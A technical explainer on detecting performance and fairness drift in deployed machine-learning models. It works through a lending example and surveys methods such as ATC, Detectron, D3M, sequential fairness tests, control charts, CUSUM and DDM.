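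- Under covariate shift, each kind of borrower defaults as often as before. The lender should expect 132 × 15% + 468 × 2.5% = 31.5 defaults, a rate of 5.25%.
- Under label shift, 60% of defaulters still have short histories, as do about 18% of those who repay. Only 58.5 defaults a day, a rate of 9.75%, would produce 132 short histories.

One estimate is within the tolerated 7% and the other is far above it, and the applications aren't enough to determine which is right. Assuming label shift suits diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption for lending, since a future default doesn't cause a short credit history, but the rise in borrowing costs violates both assumptions.

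The calculation under covariate shift is a simple case of importance weighting, which weights each old outcome by how common that kind of case has become. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume P(Y|X) is unchanged, and that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where the change originates. A lender would not meet those assumptions if its payroll feed broke in the same month that its applicants changed. There are separate methods for label shift, such as the one in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), which monitors for a change as cases arrive.

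### Estimates from the model's confidence

The simplest estimate relies on calibration. If the model's estimated risks match actual default rates, the lender can add them up for a day's 600 approved borrowers to get the expected number of defaults, about 30. Similarly, a calibrated classifier's accuracy can be estimated by averaging the probabilities it assigns to its chosen answers. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists calibrated probabilities and the absence of concept drift as the two conditions for a method of this kind. When higher borrowing costs cause concept drift, the lender's sum stays at 30 even though 48 borrowers default.

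Calibration itself often fails on unfamiliar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose, is an attempt to depend on it less:

1. Take labelled cases from the baseline and measure the model's error rate on them.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves exactly that share of baseline cases below it.
3. Take the new, unlabelled cases and count the share below the same threshold. That share is the estimated error rate.

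If 5% of the lender's baseline loans defaulted and 5% had an estimated risk above 12%, ATC sets the threshold at 12%. If 7% of next month's loans exceed that threshold, it estimates a default rate of 7%.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for models calibrated on the old data. "Two-model disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which two models, trained on the same data with different random settings, give different answers.

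| New data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

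ATC is the best method in every row, but its accuracy estimates are still off by 11 to 18 points when the new images show subgroups absent from training. An advertising campaign might bring the lender new subgroups, and the lender's tolerance is only two points. Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simplified setting where a misleading feature becomes more or less common. In the same setting, it overestimates accuracy if the range of the informative feature shrinks.

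Some later methods use information from outside the deployed model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measures how closely the deployed model agrees with the combined predictions. It reports consistent improvements over earlier methods. But the foundation model doesn't have access to the new outcomes either, so the method would count a mistake shared by both models as agreement.

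*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an evaluator that learns from past labelled datasets how the size of a shift relates to accuracy, then adapts to a new model with a few more labelled cases. That relation may not hold for a new kind of shift. Garg and colleagues had tested a simpler version on the living-things images. They fitted a line relating the drop in confidence to true accuracy on familiar subgroups, then applied it to new ones. This cut the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's average error was 10.2 points without any fitting.

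*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method whose performance estimates stay steadier than a rival method's when the mix of predicted classes changes. The method compares the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in the training data, so it presumably depends on that mix remaining relevant. Most of its errors are below ten percentage points, which might be accurate enough to detect a failing radar but not a default rate of 7%.

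### Disagreement between models

An alarm needs only evidence that the model has become unreliable, not an estimate of its accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron test, which gets this evidence by measuring how easily other models can disagree with the deployed one.

The test trains new classifiers on the original training data and rewards them for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new cases. The reward is so small that disagreeing on every new case counts for less than getting one more training case right. A classifier that performs well on the training data can therefore disagree only a little if the new cases resemble the old ones, but it can disagree often if they are unfamiliar, because the training data constrain it less. The test trains up to five classifiers in sequence, and each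 targets only the new cases on which every earlier one agreed with the deployed model. It repeats this procedure 100 times on held-out old cases and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95% of those runs. A variant compares the entropy of the combined classifiers' predictions, which measures their uncertainty, and is usually more powerful.

Ginsberg and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed, and write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels. This claim is slightly too strong, because unlabelled data can show that inputs have changed but not that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. Their test also requires access to the training data and repeated training while the system is running.

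*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that removes both requirements. D3M gives the last layer of a neural network a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. The monitor draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with rates on old data.

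The table shows how often each method detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. The KS tests on class probabilities are the ones that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

| Data | New cases | KS tests | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| Photographs from a repeat of CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 35% | 40% |
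| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 16% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

These results are impressive for so few cases, but the columns are not quite comparable. Nguyen and colleagues set D3M's significance level at 10%, while the figures they give for the older methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% level. Nguyen and colleagues also left out Detectron's entropy variant. They acknowledge that D3M's results on heart disease varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

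Every shift in the table was harmful, so it doesn't show whether the methods ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. They first trained it on data from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years. Performance barely fell, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

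### Tracking predicted errors over time

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, gives credit scoring as an example of labels arriving too late. Its method trains a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on each case. These predictions are poor, so the method uses them only to separate likely large errors from the rest. On labelled baseline data, it selects the cut-off that catches the most large errors while keeping the share of flagged cases that are wrongly flagged below 20%. In deployment, it tracks the share of all cases that are flagged and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that share, corrected for flagging mistakes, exceeds the baseline by more than a tolerance. The bounds remain valid however often the operator checks them.

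Amoukou and colleagues prove that the method controls false alarms, assuming that flagged cases with small errors do not become more common than they were at baseline. Even if this assumption holds, the method can still miss drift. For example, the rise in borrowing costs would leave the flagged share unchanged.

In simulations on four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. To test natural shifts, the researchers trained income-prediction models on each US state's 2014 census data and applied them to other states and later years. Here the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and 2% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful, which probably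 explains some of the misses.

The test also averages over the whole time since deployment, so it would be slow to detect a decline in a system that had run well for a long time. If the lender's default rate were 5% for a year and then rose to 8%, the average would take another two years to pass 7%, even if the lender knew every outcome. The lender would need to restart the average regularly.

### Input drift and lost accuracy in clinical data

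The best evidence on whether a change in inputs predicts a loss of accuracy comes from hospitals, and the results vary between studies. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) monitored a classifier that labels 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after Covid-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of Covid-19 after some delay, but the average AUROC hardly changed.

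Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. For an operator concerned about harm, their result also means that a drift alarm is a poor indicator of lost performance. However, average scores may have masked some harm. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings were more sensitive to the change.

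Kore and colleagues' drift tests also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never came close to detecting one. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in those over 65 until that increase reached 30%, and they could not explain the difference.

In other studies, drift did coincide with worse performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. When its developers introduced images from another manufacturer's equipment, another age group or another department, drift tests raised alarms and the model ranked images less accurately. But the developers had chosen abrupt changes, which are more likely to reduce performance than the gradual ones in Nguyen and colleagues'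 hospital records.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that a monitor can detect a real change that has no effect on accuracy. They altered a chest X-ray classifier's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers from which it computes its answers, in directions that do not affect those answers. A monitor of the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the outputs raised none.

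They then applied 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur and lower contrast. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. The average movement of the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) would worsen. Its typical error was less than half that of guessing the average deterioration, while the representation signals did no better than the guess. For loss of AUROC, the representation signals did better than the movement of probabilities, which did worse than guessing, so a monitor can predict one kind of harm and fail to predict another.

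The two main models in the study had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The same separation between detectable change and harm appeared in two better models. Badea and colleagues also tried a simplified form of Amoukou's method, but their error predictor explained less than 9% of the variation in error, so the weak results are little evidence about how well the original method works.

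Kore and colleagues sensibly suggest that, when labels are slow or expensive to obtain, hospitals use a drift alarm to decide when to pay for a new set.

### Random audit samples

A random audit sample measures accuracy without any assumption about the kind of drift. The operator draws recent cases at random, obtains the correct answers and counts the model's mistakes. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ with 80% power at a one-sided 5% significance level, it needs about

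n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

cases. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the top line is 0.494 + 0.301, and dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 250. The operator would raise an alarm at 34 or more mistakes, compared with an expected 25. Because mistakes come in whole numbers, the actual power is nearer 76%, and roughly 20 more cases bring it to 80%.

The size of the fall affects the number of cases needed much more than such corrections do. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 70 cases, and detecting a fall to 88% takes about 1,470. If the operator has to estimate the baseline accuracy from another sample, each sample needs about 540 cases.

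Suppose the lender's experienced staff agree with 90% of the model's decisions when they review the same applications without seeing its answers. Reviewing 250 random applications over a week would use about 36 of the 400 decisions staff can make each day. The reviews would show within days if the model had begun to misread payslips or refuse sound applicants, but not if higher borrowing costs had made old judgements too optimistic, since the staff can't see future defaults either. Audits are fastest where an expert can establish the right answer immediately, as with many X-rays.

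An audit can also fill in some of the missing outcomes. If the lender randomly approved 10 of the 400 applicants it would otherwise decline each day, it would have 250 such loans after 25 days and know all their outcomes after 115 days. If 20% defaulted, the lender would have 50 bad loans and could estimate the default rate among declined applicants to within about five percentage points. It should cap the size of these loans and exclude applicants for whom borrowing would plainly be harmful, though the estimate would then not apply to those it excluded.

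The sample has to remain random as the population changes. Kore and colleagues warn that a sampling plan that ignores drift can invalidate the evaluation. If the lender always audited 200 applications from group A and 50 from group B, it would misjudge overall accuracy once group B made up half of its applicants, unless it reweighted the results. Fifty cases are also too few to measure accuracy within group B with any precision. Cases that a drift detector flags are useful for investigation but can't replace a random sample, because they overrepresent unusual cases.

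### When predictions alter outcomes

Even a complete set of outcomes can misrepresent a model's accuracy if people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. If the staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations, only 20 occur. The share of correct warnings appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before. Retraining on those records would make the model underestimate how likely such patients are to deteriorate without extra care. Researchers call predictions "performative" when they change the outcomes they predict.

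The effect can hide drift as well as imitate it. Suppose the lender starts calling its riskiest borrowers to offer easier repayment terms, and the calls prevent five of each day's 30 defaults. If rising costs then cause five more, the default rate returns to 5% and no test on defaults will raise an alarm. Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate because of a high risk score may default because the instalments are larger.

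The operator should therefore record every action that follows a prediction and compare only cases that received the same treatment. This comparison is still imperfect because staff choose whom to help partly on information the model lacks. Withholding the intervention from a small random group solves this problem. The lender could reasonably skip its calls to a few borrowers, but a hospital usually can't withhold care from patients it believes are in danger. It can instead ask clinicians to judge a random sample of warnings on the evidence available at the time. This measures whether the warnings were reasonable, not whether they came true.

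## Detecting a change in fairness between groups

A model's overall accuracy can hold steady while its accuracy for one group falls. Suppose staff reviewers agree with 90% of the lender's decisions in both groups. If agreement falls to 80% in group B and rises to 92.5% in group A, overall agreement is still 90%, because group A supplies four fifths of the applicants. In their 2022 paper on clinical tools, Davis and colleagues call this fairness drift, meaning that performance changes differently in different groups.

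### What the lender can measure

If approval counts as the positive decision, the true-positive rate is the model's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false-positive rate is its approval rate among applicants who would default. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in every group, and equalised odds requires the same false-positive rate as well. Demographic parity requires only that the overall approval rate be the same in every group.

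| Measure | What it compares between groups | Outcomes needed | For the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval difference | Approval rates, by subtraction | None | 10 points, known the same day |
| Approval ratio | Approval rates, by division | None | 52/62, or 0.84, known the same day |
| True-positive difference | Approval rates among people who would repay | Yes, including for declined applicants | Unknown without random approvals |
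| False-positive difference | Approval rates among people who would default | Yes, including for declined applicants | Unknown without random approvals |
| Calibration by group | Default rates among people with the same estimated risk | Yes | Approved borrowers only, after 90 days |

All five measures require data on group membership. The true-positive and false-positive rates are also affected by selective labels, a problem that random approvals would solve only slowly. Of 250 randomly approved loans, about 60 would go to group B. With that sample, the default rate among the group's declined applicants could be estimated only to within about ten percentage points.

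Many lenders don't know their applicants' race or ethnicity. They can ask applicants to volunteer it and keep the answers away from the model, though people who answer may differ from those who don't. They can also infer it from a proxy, such as surname and neighbourhood. Proxy errors tend to shrink the measured gap because each labelled group contains members of the other. Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants labelled B each day belong to group A, and 40 of those labelled A belong to group B. The measured ratio is then 0.88 instead of 0.84. If group B's approval rate fell to 48%, the true ratio would be 0.77, but the proxy would still give 0.83. This assumes that the model approves mislabelled people as often as others in their true group. If it doesn't, the proxy can make the gap look either smaller or larger than it is.

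### Existence, change and limits

A dashboard that plots one gap against one limit can merge three questions: whether a disparity exists, whether it has changed from the baseline, and whether it crosses a legal or policy limit. On an ordinary day, the lender does have a disparity, since the ten-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. But the gap is the same as in the baseline, and the ratio of 0.84 is above the lender's minimum of 0.80.

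Another lender might approve 60% of applicants in both groups at first, and later only 54% in group B. That lender would have a new disparity to explain, although its approval ratio of 0.90 is further from the limit.

To test for change, the lender compares the current gap with the baseline gap and allows for chance in both:

z = (gap now − baseline gap) / √(SE²_now + SE²_baseline)

SE, the standard error of each gap, is about 1.5 percentage points for a week of applications and 0.7 for a 30-day baseline. At the 5% significance level, the weekly gap must widen from 10 points to about 13.2 before the test raises an alarm. By then the ratio is 0.79, so on weekly data this test gives no earlier warning than the limit does.

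The figure of 0.80 comes from American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

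Courts use statistical tests to decide whether a practice already in use deserves further scrutiny. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that developers who adopt such a test as a fairness metric instead use it as a target when building the model. A lender could tune its model so that the ratio of approval rates between groups is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, without asking why the rates differ.

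Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule in April 2026, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, the harm that a neutral practice does to a protected group. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that many mortgage lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, and other lenders under some state laws. The lender's limit is best understood as its own policy, since the four-fifths rule was not written for credit.

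### How often chance crosses the limit

Write p_A and p_B for the approval rates that the lender observes in a window. The ratio is below 0.80 whenever p_B − 0.8p_A is negative. If nothing has changed, this quantity averages 0.52 − 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.024. For one day, its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.8² × 0.62 × 0.38/800) = 0.038

Zero is therefore 0.63 standard errors below the average, and chance alone takes the ratio below 0.80 on about 26% of days, or about 95 days a year. Pooling a week's applications divides the standard error by √7, so the ratio falls below 0.80 by chance in 4% to 5% of weeks. Group B's 200 applicants contribute 87% of the daily variance, so extra applications from group A would barely reduce it.

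Longer windows increase detection delay. Suppose group B's approval rate falls to 48% and stays there, so the true ratio drops to 0.77 and the group gets eight fewer approvals a day. A rolling window still includes days from before the fall, which raise the ratio it measures.

| Rolling window | Chance of a ratio below 0.80 with no change | Days of drift before the window's expected ratio is below 0.80 |
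|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26% | 1 |
| 7 days | 4% to 5% | 5 |
| 28 days | 0.04% | 17 |

Group B loses about 40 approvals before the weekly ratio crosses the limit and 136 before the four-week ratio does. The daily ratio reflects the change immediately, but it would still be 0.80 or above by chance on about a third of days.

At the 5% significance level, a formal test of whether the true ratio is below 0.80 raises an alarm on a week's data only if the observed ratio is below about 0.76. It would detect the fall to 48% in 30% of weeks, or in 72% of four-week periods. AWS advises operators to set alerts for unexpected bias but gives no threshold or sample size, although in these calculations both greatly affect how often a real fall is detected.

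### Sequential tests and runtime monitors

An operator who repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with a sequential test, which accumulates evidence like a gambler's winnings and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level α. The test takes one decision from each group at a time. If the groups' average decisions differ by Δ, the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most of the order of

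(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²))

The basic test checks for any gap, so it would eventually raise an alarm over the lender's ordinary ten-point gap. Chugg and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance ε, which replaces Δ in the formula with Δ − ε. With group A at 62%, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a tolerance of 12.4 points. If group B fell to 48%, the 14-point gap would exceed the tolerance by only 1.6 points, and the bound would be about 125 times the basic test's bound for the same gap. The formula omits a constant, so the bound can't be converted into days.

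The proof covers drift only if a gap opens and stays open. A gap that closes again after a month may go undetected, although the test will often detect one that lasts long enough. Chugg and colleagues also ran experiments on credit-default, census and insurance data. Uncorrected repeated tests raised false alarms far more often than intended, and a conventional correction made them slower than the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the intended limit, but even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded it.

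Runtime monitors estimate fairness after every event, with an error interval. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents one for the difference between two groups' average credit scores, which lending itself can change. If a repayment raises a borrower's score by one point, it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N, and a default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor adds up these changes without information about the bank's policy, but it requires the effect of each outcome on the scores as an input. It also assumes that repayment is observed at once, whereas the lender waits 90 days. The paper supports the method with a mathematical proof and simulations.

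A related monitor can track approval gaps directly, provided that the underlying probabilities stay fixed. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) present it in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* with either a pointwise guarantee, under which each interval is correct with, say, 95% probability, or a uniform guarantee, under which all the intervals are correct together with that probability. The uniform guarantee requires wider intervals. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some time if it runs forever.

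Cano and colleagues also distinguish average fairness since launch from current fairness. The average responds slowly to drift, as an average default rate does. If group B's approval rate fell to 48% after 300 normal days, the lender's average ratio since launch would stay above 0.80 for another 450 days.

More recent work shows that a gap is hard to judge when it is close to the tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, audited models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They set a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap between men and women, allowed up to 4,000 queries per audit and repeated each audit 20 times. When the gap in positive predictions was 17 points, every audit detected the violation, after about 200 queries on average. When it was nine points, the average rose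 to about 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of audits ended without a verdict. When the gap was in true-positive rates and was about eight points, 70% to 80% ended without a verdict. The method takes its stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test, so it doesn't guarantee its error rates.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an operator write a limit on a gap in one line and see crossings live. It supports sliding windows and can pull an estimate towards an expected value when data are scarce. Its example rules compare the estimate with the limit without allowing for chance, so on daily data they would produce the lender's 95 false crossings a year. The researchers used the tool on December 2025 records of content moderation in the Google Play Store. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the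 month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. If an operator's data follow a weekly cycle like this, the windows should cover whole weeks.

### Changes in who applies

The approval ratio can cross its limit without any change in the model. Suppose that in both groups the lender's model approves 70% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones. If 80% of group A and 55% of group B have long histories, the approval rates are 62% and 52%.

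A campaign then attracts 50 more applicants a day from group B, all with short histories, and the model approves 15 of them. Group B now gets 119 loans a day instead of 104, but its approval rate falls to 47.6% and the ratio to 0.77. For employment, the Code of Federal Regulations has an exception for special recruiting that covers this kind of case.

The lender can check for such an effect by comparing people with similar histories, or by reweighting group B's current applicants to match the baseline mix. Here the reweighted approval rate returns to 52%. But a short credit history may itself result from past exclusion, so adjusting for every characteristic that differs between the groups can hide a disparity that the lender ought to investigate.

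### Small and intersecting groups

Small groups take longer to monitor. Detecting a fall in approvals from 52% to 42% with 80% power takes about 150 applicants. Group B has that many in a day, but a subgroup with ten applicants a day needs 15 days. Loan outcomes are even scarcer. Detecting a rise in defaults from 5% to 7% takes about 820 loans, which group A receives in two days and group B in eight. The subgroup would need more than five months, plus the label delay.

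A group's overall approval rate can stay the same while the rates for its subgroups change. Suppose equal numbers of women and men in group B apply, and 52% of each are approved. If the women's rate fell to 42% and the men's rose to 62%, group B's overall rate would still be 52%. To detect the change, the lender would have to monitor the rates for women and men within each group.

Every added combination adds another chance of a false alarm, as with tests on many columns. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose a sequential test of whether a model's loss exceeds a set limit. They warn that the test's false-alarm guarantee applies to each monitor separately. A lender monitoring 20 subgroups would need a further correction, such as Bonferroni's.

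### When measures disagree

Fairness measures can conflict even if a model makes no mistakes. Suppose 85% of group A and 75% of group B would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its true-positive rate is 100% in both groups, but its approval rates differ by ten percentage points. To equalise approval rates, the lender would have to decline people in group A who would repay or lend to people in group B who would default.

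Pitsiorlas and colleagues found larger conflicts in imperfect models. One model, trained to equalise positive predictions between groups, had a gap of 0.4 points on that measure but 32 points in true-positive rates. Another had a gap of 14 points in positive predictions but 2 points in true-positive rates, so each model passed one audit and failed the other. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing the measure as a policy decision. The lender should make that decision before an alarm, when nobody yet knows which measure would make the model look fair.

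### Fairness drift in clinical models

The most extensive evidence on fairness drift comes from surgical records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models quarter by quarter on 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. Clinicians did not use these models, so the study measures the models' predictions, not harm to patients.

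Fairness changed in only some comparisons. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients. The readmission model's accuracy also fell, but the racial gap did not widen. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Accuracy was higher for women from the start, but the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of complications in women than in men, so whether a model performs better for women or men depends on the measure.

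The study also tested whether recalibrating a model helps, but it did not test full retraining. Recalibration adjusts a model's risk estimates without fitting new patterns. The researchers could recalibrate when a drift detector found that calibration had worsened in the whole population, and they did so twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

| Gap that had widened | Effect of recalibration on the gap |
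|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | Returned close to its initial size |
| Mortality accuracy, women and men | Widened less, but not fully restored |
| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and White patients | Remained, although accuracy improved for both |

Recalibration may have had mixed effects because Davis and colleagues chose each update for the whole population, 91% of whom were men. They did not correct for their many comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also left out patients who were neither Black nor White, because the quarterly samples of these patients were too small.

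A smaller gap between groups sometimes meant that the model had become worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women but worsened for men, which brought the two closer together. Recalibration then helped men more than women and left a wider gap than the model had in later years without it. Judged by the gap alone, fairness would have seemed to improve as the model drifted and worsen when it was recalibrated, so operators also need to record each group's performance.

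## Testing continuously as new data arrive

A significance level of 5% limits false alarms for a single look at the data, but a monitor looks every day. Suppose the lender's approval rate hasn't changed and the lender tests each day's applications separately at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

If each test pools all the data since launch, successive results are related, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) generated 1,000 sequences of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6. For each sequence, they computed a standard lower bound on the average, which should be too high only 10% of the time. The bound met that target at any one sample size, but when they recomputed it as new values arrived, the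 share of sequences in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%.

The lender could divide the 5% by 30, so that raising an alarm on any one day would require a difference of about three standard errors, but it would have to stop testing after 30 days. To continue indefinitely, it could give the i-th look a share of the 5% proportional to 1/i². By the thirtieth look, an alarm would require the approval rate to be about four standard errors from the baseline, and this threshold would keep rising. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections reduce statistical power because they ignore the overlap between successive looks.

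### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to monitor production. A control chart doesn't try to prevent every false alarm. Instead, its user chooses how often false alarms should occur. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when the latest measurement is more than three standard errors (three sigma) from the baseline:

|p_t − p₀| > 3σ

Here p_t is the approval rate on day t, p₀ is the baseline of 60%, and σ is the same daily standard error as in the proportion test, 1.55 percentage points. The chart therefore raises an alarm when the approval rate is below about 55.4% or above about 64.6%.

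The average run length is the expected number of measurements up to the first alarm. If nothing has changed, a three-sigma chart has a 0.27% chance of an alarm each day and an average run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370 days. Individual runs vary widely. Half end within 256 days, and the lender has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Suppose the approval rate falls from 60% to 57% and stays there, a shift of about two daily standard errors. Each day's rate then has a 14% to 15% chance of falling below the chart's lower limit, so the chart takes about seven days on average to signal the drop. It takes more than two weeks in about one case in nine.

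The chart is slow because, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, it decides from the current observation alone and discards recent history. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive days. For a fall in approvals, it starts from S₀ = 0 and computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (p₀ − p_t)/σ − k)

A CUSUM chart signals a fall in a metric when its running sum, S_t, exceeds a threshold, h. The chart subtracts an allowance, k, from the sum every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, both measured in standard errors.

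If the approval rate were 57% every day, each day would add 1.94 − 0.5 = 1.44 to the sum. The sum would reach 1.44, 2.87, 4.31 and 5.75, raising an alarm on the fourth day. The three-sigma chart would never raise one, because 57% is inside its limits.

*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from the statistics software maker JMP, compares the two charts at these settings. The table adds the lender's equivalent approval rates.

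| Shift in standard errors | Lender's approval rate | Three-sigma chart, average days to alarm | CUSUM, average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 58.5% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 56.9% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 55.4% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 53.8% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At comparable false-alarm rates, the CUSUM takes about four days to detect the fall to 57%. Its advantage over the three-sigma chart is much greater for smaller shifts, but the chart is faster for shifts above about 2.5 standard errors. An operator can run both, which produces somewhat more false alarms. A smaller k makes the CUSUM more sensitive to small shifts, and the operator can then raise h to restore the run length.

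These figures hold only if σ is correct and the days are independent. If the true standard deviation is 2.5 points instead of 1.55, the three-sigma chart will produce a false alarm about every 16 days. Estimating σ from past daily rates corrects this, but it doesn't help if low days tend to follow low days. A CUSUM adds up such a run as if each day were new evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the standard CUSUM would raise a false alarm every few weeks instead of every 15 months. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's rate from earlier days and chart the forecast errors, which should be nearly independent.

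### DDM and ADWIN

Researchers in machine learning developed their own detectors for streams of predictions whose correct answers arrive one at a time. The drift detection method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, monitors a model's error rate:

1. After i cases, compute the error rate p_i so far and its standard error s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. Record p_min and s_min, the values at the point where p_i + s_i has been lowest.
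3. Issue a warning if p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and begin to store new cases.
4. Declare drift if p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min. Retrain the model on the stored cases and start again.

DDM assumes that errors are independent and that a learning model's error rate falls or stays level without drift. It has no proven limit on false alarms. Its three-standard-error rule resembles a control chart's, but DDM applies the rule after every case and measures from the lowest point so far, which may be low by chance.

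The risk of a false alarm is especially high in the early cases. DDM usually starts testing after 30 cases. If the lender counts a default as an error, its first 30 loans have a 21% chance of including no defaults. Then p_min and s_min are both zero, and the rule, applied literally, signals drift at the next default.

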